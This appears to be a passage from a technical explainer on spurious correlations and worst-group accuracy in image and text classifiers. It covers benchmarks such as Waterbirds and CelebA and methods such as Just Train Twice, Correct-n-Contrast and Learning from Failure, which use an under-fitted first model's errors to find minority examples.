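# Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast: finding spurious features with an under-fitted first model, and what the second training run costs

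## Spurious correlations and worst-group accuracy

A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a few classes. In those examples, a property of the inputs may often occur with a label without determining it. Most photographs of gulls show the sea, for instance, but the sea does not make the bird a gull. Researchers call such a property a spurious attribute, and a classifier that relies on it makes mistakes on inputs where the usual pairing doesn't hold. Two methods try to fix this by training a network twice. *Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) repeats the examples the first network got wrong when training the second, and *Correct-N-Contrast* (CnC; Zhang, Sohoni et al., 2022) trains the second network by comparing pairs of examples.

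Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced the usual test case, an image dataset called Waterbirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The classifier has to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (everything else). In the training set 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, give the resulting counts for the 4,795 training images:

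| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Suppose a model uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land. It classifies 4,555 images (95.0%) correctly and the other 240 incorrectly. Someone who saw only the overall accuracy could not tell that the model ignored the bird.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) considers a slightly less extreme model, whose answer matches the spurious attribute with probability 1 − ε. Its error rate is ε where the attribute agrees with the label and 1 − ε where it does not. With ε = 0.02, the paper's value for Waterbirds, the model misclassifies 2% of the first kind of image and 98% of the second, but its average accuracy is still about 93%.

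### Groups, and training for the worst one

Each of the four cells in the table is a group, which contains all examples that share one class label and one value of the spurious attribute. In the majority groups (landbirds on land, waterbirds on water), the attribute agrees with the label, and in the minority groups it does not.

The formal name for ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible:

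$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

The loss ℓ grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class y for the input x. Every example has equal weight in the average loss, so the 56 waterbirds on land have 1.2% of the total weight, and a rule that misclassifies all of them adds little to the average loss.

Worst-group accuracy exposes that failure. It is the accuracy on whichever group the model f handles worst:

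$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \; P\big(f_\theta(x) = y \mid \text{group } g\big)$$

The background-only model has a worst-group accuracy of zero. Jo and colleagues explain that changing the mix of groups cannot push overall accuracy below worst-group accuracy, as long as each group still contains the same kind of inputs.

If someone has recorded the group of every training example, training can aim at the worst group directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the overall average with the highest of the group averages, where n_g is the number of examples in group g:

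$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and scales each update to the network by the weight of the example's group. Liu and colleagues treat its worst-group accuracy as an upper bound for methods that lack group labels on the training data, although this convention has no mathematical guarantee.

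Large networks can fit every training example, including the untypical ones. When Sagawa and colleagues ran ordinary training to that point, worst-group accuracy was at least 99.9% on the training data, but on new images it was only 60.0% for Waterbirds and 41.1% for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on new CelebA images was also 41.1%. Once every example's loss is close to zero, so is the worst group's, and group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce.

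Early stopping and weight decay both keep a network from fitting its training data so completely. Early stopping ends training after a few epochs, or passes through the training set, before the network has fitted the atypical examples. Weight decay, also called an L2 penalty, adds a term λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the squared size of the network's weights and λ is a constant. A large weight then has to reduce the original loss by enough to offset the penalty it adds, so with a high λ the network can fit only fairly simple rules. The default λ for ResNet-50, the image network in most of these experiments, is 0.0001. When Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 0.1 on CelebA, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 41.1% to 86.7%. Stopping after one epoch instead of fifty gave 88.3%.

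### The other benchmarks

In CelebA, the classifier predicts whether the person in a photograph has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. The 162,770 training images include 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men. A minority group here is one that goes against the correlation, whatever its size. Blond hair is correlated with being female, so non-blond women count as a minority group even though they are the largest of the four groups.

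CelebA also differs from Waterbirds in that its spurious feature, gender, is a poor predictor of hair colour on its own. Labelling every woman blond and every man non-blond is correct for 55% of the training images, while labelling everyone non-blond is correct for 85%. The rarity of the blond label is therefore probably part of the reason for low worst-group accuracy. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found large class imbalances, in addition to group imbalances, in three of the four standard benchmarks, the exception being MultiNLI.

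In MultiNLI, the classifier reads a pair of sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"). The crowd workers who wrote the material often used these words in contradictions, so 76% of the pairs with a negation are contradictions, compared with 30% of those without. The smallest of the six groups is entailment with a negation, with 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs.

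CivilComments-WILDS comes from the *WILDS* (2020) benchmark collection. The task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black or White. The eight identities and two labels make 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. The smallest group, toxic comments that mention a religion other than Christianity or Islam, has 1,003 of the 269,038 training comments. Group DRO does not work with overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues ran it on four coarser groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity.

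The most severe case is an artificial dataset, Colored MNIST. Zhang and colleagues sorted the handwritten digits of MNIST into five classes (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), gave each class a colour, and applied that colour to 99.5% of the class's training images. The remaining 0.5% is about 240 images, spread over 20 minority groups of roughly a dozen each. Other papers use the name Colored MNIST for different data. The version in Jo and colleagues has two classes, two colours and a quarter of its labels deliberately flipped, so its scores are not comparable with those on Zhang and colleagues' version.

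### What ordinary training scores

The figures below are percentages on test data. The Colored MNIST figures come from Zhang and colleagues. The rest come from Liu and colleagues, who took most of their Group DRO results from Sagawa and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Label | Spurious attribute | Smallest training group | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
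| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3 | 72.6 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 1,387 of 162,770 | 95.6 | 47.2 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | Negation word | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.4 | 67.9 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments-WILDS | Toxic or not | Identity mentioned | 1,003 of 269,038 | 92.6 | 57.4 | 69.9 |
| Colored MNIST | One of five digit pairs | Colour | About 12 of 48,000 | 20.1 | 0.0 | 78.5 |

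The table's average accuracy is weighted for Waterbirds but not for Colored MNIST. The Waterbirds test set has far more minority images than the training set, to make the minority scores reliable. *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on a related training method, lists 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data. In the ERM run of Liu and colleagues, the four accuracies were 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. Their weighted average is the 97.3% in the table, whereas counting every test image equally would give about 86%. On Colored MNIST the test digits have random colours and the average is unweighted, so a model that used colour alone would be right one time in five, almost exactly ERM's score.

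ERM fails much less severely on Waterbirds. The network correctly classifies nearly three quarters of the waterbirds on land, so it has learned a good deal about birds as well as backgrounds, and its mistakes are less informative about which images break the correlation.

The group with the lowest accuracy is not always the smallest. On MultiNLI, ERM did worst on neutral pairs with a negation (67.9%) and scored 80.4% on the smaller group of entailments with a negation. On CivilComments-WILDS, the worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians. Only 9.1% of the training comments that mention Christians are toxic, compared with 11.3% of the whole training set, so mentioning Christians is weakly correlated with the non-toxic label.

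Some worst-group figures also rest on few examples. The CelebA test set contains 180 blond men, and Sagawa and colleagues estimate that this small sample gives ERM's score a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. A difference of two or three points between methods on that dataset is therefore weak evidence on its own that one method is better.

The baseline is a bigger source of uncertainty. For ordinary training (ERM), Liu and colleagues tried three combinations of learning rate (the size of each training step) and weight decay on each image dataset. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations, varying the batch size too, and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Their ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% in the table. Much of a new method's apparent gain over ERM can therefore depend on how thoroughly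 ERM was tuned.

### The missing group labels

Group DRO recovers much of the lost accuracy, but it requires a group label for every training example. For CivilComments-WILDS, that means having people check each of 269,038 comments for all eight identities. Liu and colleagues regard this expense as the main obstacle. Zhang and colleagues add that the groups may be unknown in advance, in which case annotators can't label them.

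JTT and CnC use group labels only on a validation set, a smaller set of examples used to choose settings. The validation set has 1,199 images for Waterbirds and 19,867 for CelebA. This removes most of the labelling work, but someone still has to know which attribute is spurious before labelling the validation set, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

Both methods first train a model that they deliberately keep from fitting all its data, and use its predictions in place of spurious-attribute labels for the training set. If the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the real distinction, this model will rely mostly on the attribute, and many of its mistakes will be on examples where the attribute is misleading. Both methods then train a second model on the same data, using the first model's predictions to choose which examples to repeat (Just Train Twice) or compare (Correct-n-Contrast).

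## Under-fitting the first model so that it learns the spurious feature

JTT and CnC both depend on the first model learning the spurious attribute before the real distinction, which is not guaranteed. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested this by swapping which feature was the target and which was spurious. They coloured handwritten digits so that 99% of the images of each digit had that digit's own colour. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the colour, then tested both on images in which digit and colour were unrelated. The colour network scored 99.97%, about the same as a network trained on data without the correlation. The digit network scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% without the correlation.

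The same thing happened with photographs of objects under ten kinds of visual corruption, such as snow and fog. Accuracy at naming the corruption was 98.3% despite the correlation, while accuracy at naming the object fell from 80.0% to 22.7%. A correlated feature therefore does harm only if it is easier to learn than the target. Neural networks tend to learn simple features rather than complex ones, which researchers call simplicity bias.

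Nam and colleagues also tracked the loss during training. It quickly fell to almost zero on images that followed the colour rule. On images that broke the rule, it rose at first and began to fall only after the loss on the rule-following images was almost zero.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, saw a similar pattern in BERT, a pretrained language model. They appended a number to the second sentence in 30% of the MultiNLI training pairs, and the number encoded the correct label in 60% to 90% of those pairs. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test pairs with the right number and almost 0% on test pairs with a wrong one.

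### Why the easy feature comes first

The loss function is part of the explanation. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the network's score for that class has size 1 − p, so an example has a large effect on the network's updates while p is low and very little once p is close to 1.

If a Waterbirds model can use only the background, p starts at 0.5 for every image. The 4,555 majority images pull towards the rule "water means waterbird" with a combined strength of about 2,278, and the 240 minority images pull against it with a combined strength of 120. Training strengthens the rule until the two pulls balance at about 228 each, when p is 0.95 on the majority images and 0.05 on the minority images.

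Each majority image now has a tenth of its original influence on training, so it contributes little to learning what the bird looks like. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes spurious correlations to this kind of effect, called gradient starvation, in which a network captures only the statistically dominant features. The minority images keep almost all their influence, but the network cannot reduce their loss by using the background. It has to learn features of the bird or memorise details of individual photographs, which fits the delay that Nam and colleagues observed.

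Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for the spurious feature to come first. Let α be the share of training examples in the majority groups, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious feature and of the real (core) feature. The condition is

$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

The factor 2α − 1 is the majority share minus the minority share. Minority examples cancel part of the pull towards the spurious feature, whereas all examples pull the same way on the core feature. If the condition holds, then for a period at the start of training the expected loss is below log 2 on every majority example and above it on every minority example. With two classes, a loss of log 2 corresponds to p = 0.5, so on average over random starting weights the model is right about the majority groups and wrong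 about the minority groups. An error set collected in that period would ideally contain all the minority examples and no others.

The proof covers a simplified case in which the network is very wide and its output is approximately linear in its weights. It also leaves "strength" as an unspecified non-negative number. Fazla and Hashemi therefore also trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and, every few epochs, fed it the birds and the backgrounds separately. For landbirds on land, the network's response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird.

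On Waterbirds, where α = 0.95, the condition requires the background to be only 1.11 times as strong as the bird. On CelebA, just 55% of the training images follow the correlation, so gender would have to be almost ten times as strong as hair colour. The condition therefore probably doesn't explain what a first model learns on CelebA.

A feature's strength also depends on details of the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a comparison of training algorithms, includes an experiment on images of digits in which a single pixel was the spurious feature. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature, and the simplicity bias of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training algorithm, was an advantage. When the pixel was brighter, SGD concentrated on it and did worse than Muon, a newer algorithm that learned both features at the same time. Under-fitting therefore exposes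 the dominant feature, which may not be the spurious one.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, summarises evidence that networks first learn differences between the class averages, then covariances, and only later more complex statistics. It also raises the possibility that networks learn the most frequent patterns first, and that these tend to be simple. If so, a network might not learn a simple spurious feature first when few examples contain it.

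The amount of data also affects which feature a model learns, according to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026). The paper treats learning as compression, where the aim is to minimize the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to describe the labels given that rule. A rule based on the background is short, but each exception adds bits, and larger datasets contain more exceptions. A longer rule based on the bird gives a smaller total only when there are enough exceptions. In the paper's experiments, networks moved from simple to complex features along the path the theory predicts. A small training set should therefore keep a model relying on the shortcut, just as a short training run does.

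In 2021, Liu and colleagues said it was still an open question why early-stopped models learn spurious correlations so consistently. The later theory gives conditions under which this should happen, but no way to check them on a new dataset without knowing the spurious feature.

### Too much training and too little

The first model stops being useful if it is trained for too long. Sagawa and colleagues measured ERM's accuracy on the training data. The table gives the worst-group accuracy in percent, with the average in brackets.

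| | Trained to convergence | Strong weight decay | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100.0 (100.0) | 35.7 (97.6) | 7.1 (86.2) |
| CelebA | 99.9 (100.0) | 40.4 (95.7) | 14.2 (91.3) |
| MultiNLI | 99.9 (99.9) | – | 78.6 (91.5) |

The fully trained Waterbirds network classifies all 4,795 training images correctly, so its error set is empty. JTT would have no examples to repeat, and its second run would be ordinary training. CnC needs pairs of images with the same class but different predictions, and there would be none because every prediction matches its label.

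Both forms of under-fitting bring the training errors back, but early stopping brings back more. With strong weight decay, the Waterbirds network misclassifies about 115 training images. With early stopping, it misclassifies about 660. The minority groups contain only 240 images, so most of these errors must come from the majority groups. The early-stopped network also misclassifies more of the worst group. If that group is the 56 waterbirds on land, it misclassifies 52 of them, and the network with weight decay misclassifies 36.

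On MultiNLI, the early-stopped BERT already fits 78.6% of its worst group. Errors on the training set are a much weaker signal there.

Stopping far too soon fails for the opposite reason. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, point out that with too few epochs JTT's error set approaches the whole training set. On Waterbirds, which has only two classes, the error set is smaller than that. A network that guesses at random gets about half the images wrong, and one that calls every bird a landbird misclassifies the 1,113 waterbirds, 95% of which are on water. In both cases, the background has no effect on which images the network gets wrong. Liu and colleagues found that JTT's final accuracy on Waterbirds drops when the first model trains for too few or too many epochs.

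### The published settings

JTT uses early stopping for all its first models. CnC uses strong weight decay on Waterbirds and CelebA and early stopping on its other two benchmarks. The image models are pretrained ResNet-50 networks, except on Colored MNIST, where CnC uses LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. The text models are BERT. All eight first models are trained with SGD.

| Method | Benchmark | Epochs | Learning rate | Weight decay | Batch size |
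|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Waterbirds | 60 | 0.00001 | 1 | 64 |
| JTT | CelebA | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 128 |
| JTT | MultiNLI | 2 | 0.00002 | 0 | 32 |
| JTT | CivilComments-WILDS | 2 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 16 |
| CnC | Waterbirds | 300 | 0.001 | 1 | 128 |
| CnC | CelebA | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 128 |
| CnC | Colored MNIST | 5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 32 |
| CnC | CivilComments-WILDS | 2 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 16 |

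JTT stops training its first model early on both Waterbirds and CelebA, after 60 epochs and one epoch respectively. Waterbirds is a far smaller dataset, so the two runs process about 288,000 and 163,000 images. The second model may train for up to 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 5 on the text datasets.

JTT and CnC use the same weight decay on Waterbirds, but it shrinks the weights much more in CnC. In the usual implementation of SGD, each step shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, and the momentum of 0.9 that both teams used makes the effect about ten times larger. Over JTT's roughly 4,500 steps, this shrinkage alone would remove about a third of each weight. CnC's learning rate is a hundred times higher and its run is more than twice as long, so any weight that the loss did not keep rebuilding would shrink to almost zero. JTT's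 first model under-fits mainly because it stops after 60 epochs at a very low learning rate. CnC's first model can train for the full 300 epochs because weight decay keeps it from fitting the exceptions.

Zhang and colleagues considered three candidates for the first model: a standard model, one with high weight decay, and one trained for few epochs. They kept the candidate with the largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy on the validation set, because a large gap suggests that the model relies on the spurious attribute.

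BERT needs a different approach, because weight decay doesn't help much. When Sagawa and colleagues increased the penalty for BERT on MultiNLI, worst-group results were similar or worse. BERT is usually trained with AdamW, a version of Adam. Liu and colleagues used the validation set to choose between AdamW and SGD for each of JTT's two models, and on both text datasets the best combination was SGD for the first model and AdamW for the second. Zhang and colleagues also chose SGD for the first model on CivilComments-WILDS.

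SGD probably has this effect partly because it trains the network more slowly. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so each step moves the weight by roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient is. SGD multiplies the learning rate by the gradient, so at a learning rate of 0.00001 and with gradients well below 1, it changes the network much less than Adam does in the same number of steps.

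SGD may also learn different features from Adam. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied small two-layer networks on artificial data in which one coordinate separates the classes fairly well and adding a second improves the separation. They proved that gradient descent learns a straight boundary based on the first coordinate alone, while a simplified form of Adam learns a bent boundary that uses both. In their experiments, Adam also gave higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. SGD's preference for simpler features would then make it worse for training a final model but useful for a first model that is meant to learn the spurious feature. Neither the JTT paper nor the CnC paper gives this explanation, and their experiments do not separate it from the difference in speed.

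### Earlier methods: small models and small samples

Before JTT, researchers had trained pairs of models on text and found ways to limit the first one without tuning a stopping epoch. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019), Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues used a model too simple to learn the task well. It averages the word vectors in each sentence and so ignores word order. They trained it for five epochs and collected the "forgettable" examples, which the model either never classified correctly or classified correctly and later misclassified.

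On MultiNLI, 63,390 of the 392,703 training pairs were forgettable for this model, and they tended to break the known spurious correlations. A word such as "not" or "never" appears in the second sentence of 31.5% of all contradictions in the training set, but only 9.9% of the forgettable ones.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues then trained BERT for three epochs on all the data and three more on the forgettable pairs alone. They tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, and accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. When the three extra epochs used an equal number of random pairs instead, HANS accuracy was 63.6%, so the choice of examples accounts for nearly all of the gain.

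BERT's own 17,748 forgettable examples gave 68.9%, which is notable because a large network can eventually fit its training data. A record of mistakes made during training includes those the network later corrects, whereas JTT's error set contains only its mistakes at a single point in training.

Utama and colleagues limited the data instead. Their first model has the same architecture as the main one but trains on a small random subset, then makes predictions for the remaining examples. Because it did not train on those examples, it can memorise its own subset completely without emptying the error set.

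One epoch on 5,000 examples was too little training, since BERT still gave most of its predictions a probability of about 0.4, barely above the one in three expected from guessing. Three epochs on 2,000 examples made it far more confident. The main model then trains with each example weighted by 1 − p, where p is the first model's probability for the correct label.

This weighting raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.6%. It reached 69.2% with a first model that researchers had designed by hand around the known bias, so the automatic version was only 0.6 points less accurate.

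### Learning from Failure: changing the loss

Nam and colleagues kept the full network, the full dataset and a full-length training run, and changed the loss. Their method, Learning from Failure, trains a "biased" model with generalised cross-entropy:

$$\text{GCE}(p) = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

Here p is again the probability of the correct class. As q approaches 0, the expression approaches −log p, the ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 1 it is simply 1 − p. Differentiating with respect to the network's parameters θ shows what the change does:

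$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{1-p^q}{q} \;=\; -p^{\,q-1}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta} \;=\; p^q\left(-\frac{1}{p}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta}\right) \;=\; p^q\,\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial\theta}$$

The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by p^q, which removes most of the influence of examples that the model gets wrong and little of the influence of those it already gets right. With q = 0.5, the factor is 0.95 for an example with p = 0.9 and 0.32 for one with p = 0.1. With q = 0.7, the value that Nam and colleagues used throughout, the factors are 0.93 and 0.20.

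In the Waterbirds model that uses only the background, the majority and minority images balance at p = 0.95 under ordinary cross-entropy, with a pull of about 228 on each side. With q = 0.5, they balance at p = 0.997, where the 240 minority images exert a total pull of only about 13. The model's background-based predictions become more confident, and the minority images put little pressure on it to learn about the birds.

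A "debiased" model trains in step with the biased one. For each small batch of examples, the algorithm

1. updates the biased model with generalised cross-entropy;
2. computes a weight for each example from the ordinary cross-entropy (CE) of both models;
3. updates the debiased model with the weighted cross-entropy.

The weight is

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{biased}}(x)}{\text{CE}_{\text{biased}}(x) + \text{CE}_{\text{debiased}}(x)}$$

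Suppose the biased model gives a waterbird on land a probability of 0.05 for the correct class, and the debiased model gives it 0.4. The losses are 3.00 and 0.92, and the weight is 0.77. For a landbird on land, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.8, the weight is 0.04, so the waterbird counts about 18 times as much. Nam and colleagues computed the weights from a moving average of each example's loss to reduce fluctuations.

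Learning from Failure tested its method on a ten-colour version of Colored MNIST in which 99.5% of the training images had the colour paired with their digit. On test images whose colour was unrelated to the digit, the method reached 63.4% accuracy, compared with 35.3% for ordinary training and 59.7% for Group DRO, which used the colour labels. For hair colour in CelebA, it raised average accuracy over the four groups from 70.3% to 84.2%, close to Group DRO's 85.4%.

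These gains depended on the modified loss. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased model with ordinary cross-entropy, the debiased model scored 49.9% on a version of Colored MNIST in which 99% of images follow the rule, about the same as ordinary training at 50.3%. With generalised cross-entropy it scored 74.0%. A model trained to the end with the ordinary loss partly learns the digits as well, which makes it less useful for training the debiased model. JTT also uses the ordinary loss, but avoids this problem by stopping early.

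Other teams had less success with the method. Liu and colleagues tuned q for each dataset and found these worst-group accuracies, in percent:

| | ERM | Learning from Failure | Chosen q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 78.0 | 0.5 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 77.2 | 0.5 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 70.2 | 0.1 |
| CivilComments-WILDS | 57.4 | 58.8 | 0.00001 |

The q selected in the search on CivilComments-WILDS was 0.00001, which makes the loss practically identical to ordinary cross-entropy and in effect turns the biasing off. Liu and colleagues also argue that alternating updates to the two models tend to destabilise training, whereas JTT computes its error set only once.

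On the five-class Colored MNIST of Zhang and colleagues, Learning from Failure had a worst-group accuracy of 0.0% and an average accuracy of 25.0%. These results are hard to reconcile with the 63.4% that Nam and colleagues reported on a similar dataset in the original paper, although the training recipes differed. Zhang and colleagues trained for 20 epochs, while Nam and colleagues trained for 100 with Adam.

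### Biased models for choosing training data

Fazla and Hashemi use a biased model to choose which examples to keep. Standard measures of an example's difficulty depend on the model's loss or prediction error, which don't separate the effect of the background from that of the bird, so an ordinary landbird can look difficult just because it is on water.

To separate the two, they first train a model to rely on the spurious feature, and after every epoch they recompute each example's weight as

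$$\lambda_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\text{median loss}}\right)$$

An example with almost no loss has a weight close to 1, one with the median loss has a weight of 0.37, and one with three times the median loss has a weight of 0.05. This weighting, like generalised cross-entropy, reinforces whatever the model learned first.

They then freeze the biased model and train a "core" model, adding the logarithm of the biased model's probabilities to the core model's scores before computing the loss. If the biased model gives the correct class a probability of 0.98, the core model has little to learn from that example. If the probability is 0.02, the core model has to make up a deficit of 3.9 in the score, and in a dataset like Waterbirds it can do that only by using the bird.

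Each example's accumulated loss under the biased model measures how difficult its spurious feature is, and its accumulated loss under the core model measures how difficult its core feature is. Fazla and Hashemi used these two losses to select 10% of the Waterbirds training set, about 480 images. Ordinary training on this selection improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33% over a standard ERM model, without group labels on the training data.

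## What the misclassified examples are

If the first model used only the spurious attribute, its error set (the training examples it misclassifies) would contain every minority example and nothing else. Real error sets are a long way from that. Their make-up can be described by recall, precision and enrichment. If E is the error set, n the number of training examples and n_g the number in group g, then

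$$\text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap g|}{n_g}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap g|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{precision}}{n_g/n} = \frac{\text{recall}}{|E|/n}$$

Recall is the share of a group's examples that end up in the error set, and precision is the group's share of the error set. Enrichment is precision divided by the group's share of the training data. It also equals the group's error rate divided by the first model's overall error rate, so a group with an enrichment of 1 has the same error rate as the training data overall.

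Liu and colleagues measured all three for the group on which ERM has its lowest test accuracy. The last column below shows the size of the error set relative to the training set, calculated as recall divided by enrichment.

| Benchmark | Worst group | Share of training data | Recall | Precision | Enrichment | Size of error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 15.9 | 5% |
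| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 10.4 | 9% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral, with negation | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 2.2 | 30% |
| CivilComments-WILDS | Toxic, mentions Christians | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 8.6 | 11% |

The first models misclassify most of the worst group, but they also misclassify many examples from other groups. Even on Waterbirds, four in five misclassified images belong to other groups. On MultiNLI, the first model gets about 30% of the training pairs wrong, and only one in 45 of those errors comes from the worst group.

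### The Waterbirds error set, reconstructed

The JTT paper gives rates but not counts, though the rates determine the counts to within one or two images. The error set contains 87.5% of the 56 waterbirds on land, which is 49 images. These make up 19.1% of the error set, so it has about 257 images. For each other group, multiplying its enrichment by its share of the training data gives its share of the error set. Landbirds on water, for example, make up 6.97 × 3.8% = 26.5% of the error set, or about 68 images.

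| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Errors (reconstructed) | Share of error set | Share of group misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 19% | 88% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.97 | 68 | 26% | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 136 | 53% | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 4 | 2% | 0.1% |

More than half of the misclassified images are waterbirds on water, a majority group. The two minority groups account for 117 errors, or 46%. The first model classifies the other 123 minority images correctly.

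Class explains the pattern better than background does. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images but 72% of the error set. Liu and colleagues suggest that label imbalance is the cause, because an under-fitted model trained on far more landbirds than waterbirds tends to predict "landbird" when its confidence is low.

### What theory predicts

Garg and colleagues, who use a first model's errors to build a tree-shaped classifier, proved a formula for the minority share of an error set. Let y be the label and a the class that the spurious attribute suggests, with two classes. Let ρ be the probability that the two agree. The model departs from a with probability ε, so, as before, it is wrong on a share ε of majority examples and 1 − ε of minority examples. Its overall error rate is

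$$P(\text{error}) = \epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a misclassified example belongs to a minority group is

$$P(a \neq y \mid \text{error}) = \frac{P(\text{error} \mid a \neq y)\,P(a \neq y)}{P(\text{error})} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With ε = 0, all the misclassified examples come from the minority groups. For Waterbirds, Garg and colleagues use ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, so the minority groups' share of the misclassified examples is 0.049 / (0.019 + 0.049) = 72%, about 14 times their 5% share of the training data.

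Rearranging the formula shows that minority examples make up more than half of the error set only if ε is less than 1 − ρ. On Waterbirds, this means that most errors come from the majority groups once the model's prediction disagrees with the background on more than 5% of images.

The predicted 72% is well above the reconstructed 46%. Applying the formula's error rates to each group shows where the two differ:

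| Group | Errors predicted with ε = 0.02 | Errors reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 55 | 49 |
| Landbirds on water | 180 | 68 |
| Waterbirds on water | 21 | 136 |
| Landbirds on land | 70 | 4 |
| Total | 326 | 257 |

The theorem assumes the same ε for both classes, so it predicts 250 misclassified landbirds and 76 misclassified waterbirds. The reconstruction has 72 and 185. A bias towards predicting "landbird" produces this difference, because it adds errors among waterbirds on either background and removes errors among landbirds. A larger ε would also lower the predicted minority share, but it would add far more errors among landbirds on land than among waterbirds on water, which is the opposite of what happened.

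Class imbalance is probably not the whole explanation. On water backgrounds, the first model classifies 87% of the waterbirds but only 37% of the landbirds as waterbirds, so it has already learned something about the birds themselves.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that severe class imbalance can spoil the separation, since even at a small error rate, the misclassified examples from a very large class can outnumber the real minority. They also found that errors can't reveal a rare group that the first model learns easily. In a digit dataset with 95% of the eights removed, ordinary training still scored 93.9% on its worst group, and the first model classified many of the eights correctly.

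### Rare classes in the other error sets

CelebA departs much further from the formula. With ρ = 0.55 and ε = 0.02, the formula predicts that minority groups make up 98% of the error set, but about three quarters of the errors are blond women, a majority group with an enrichment of 5.42. Blond people of either gender make up about 86% of the error set and 15% of the training data.

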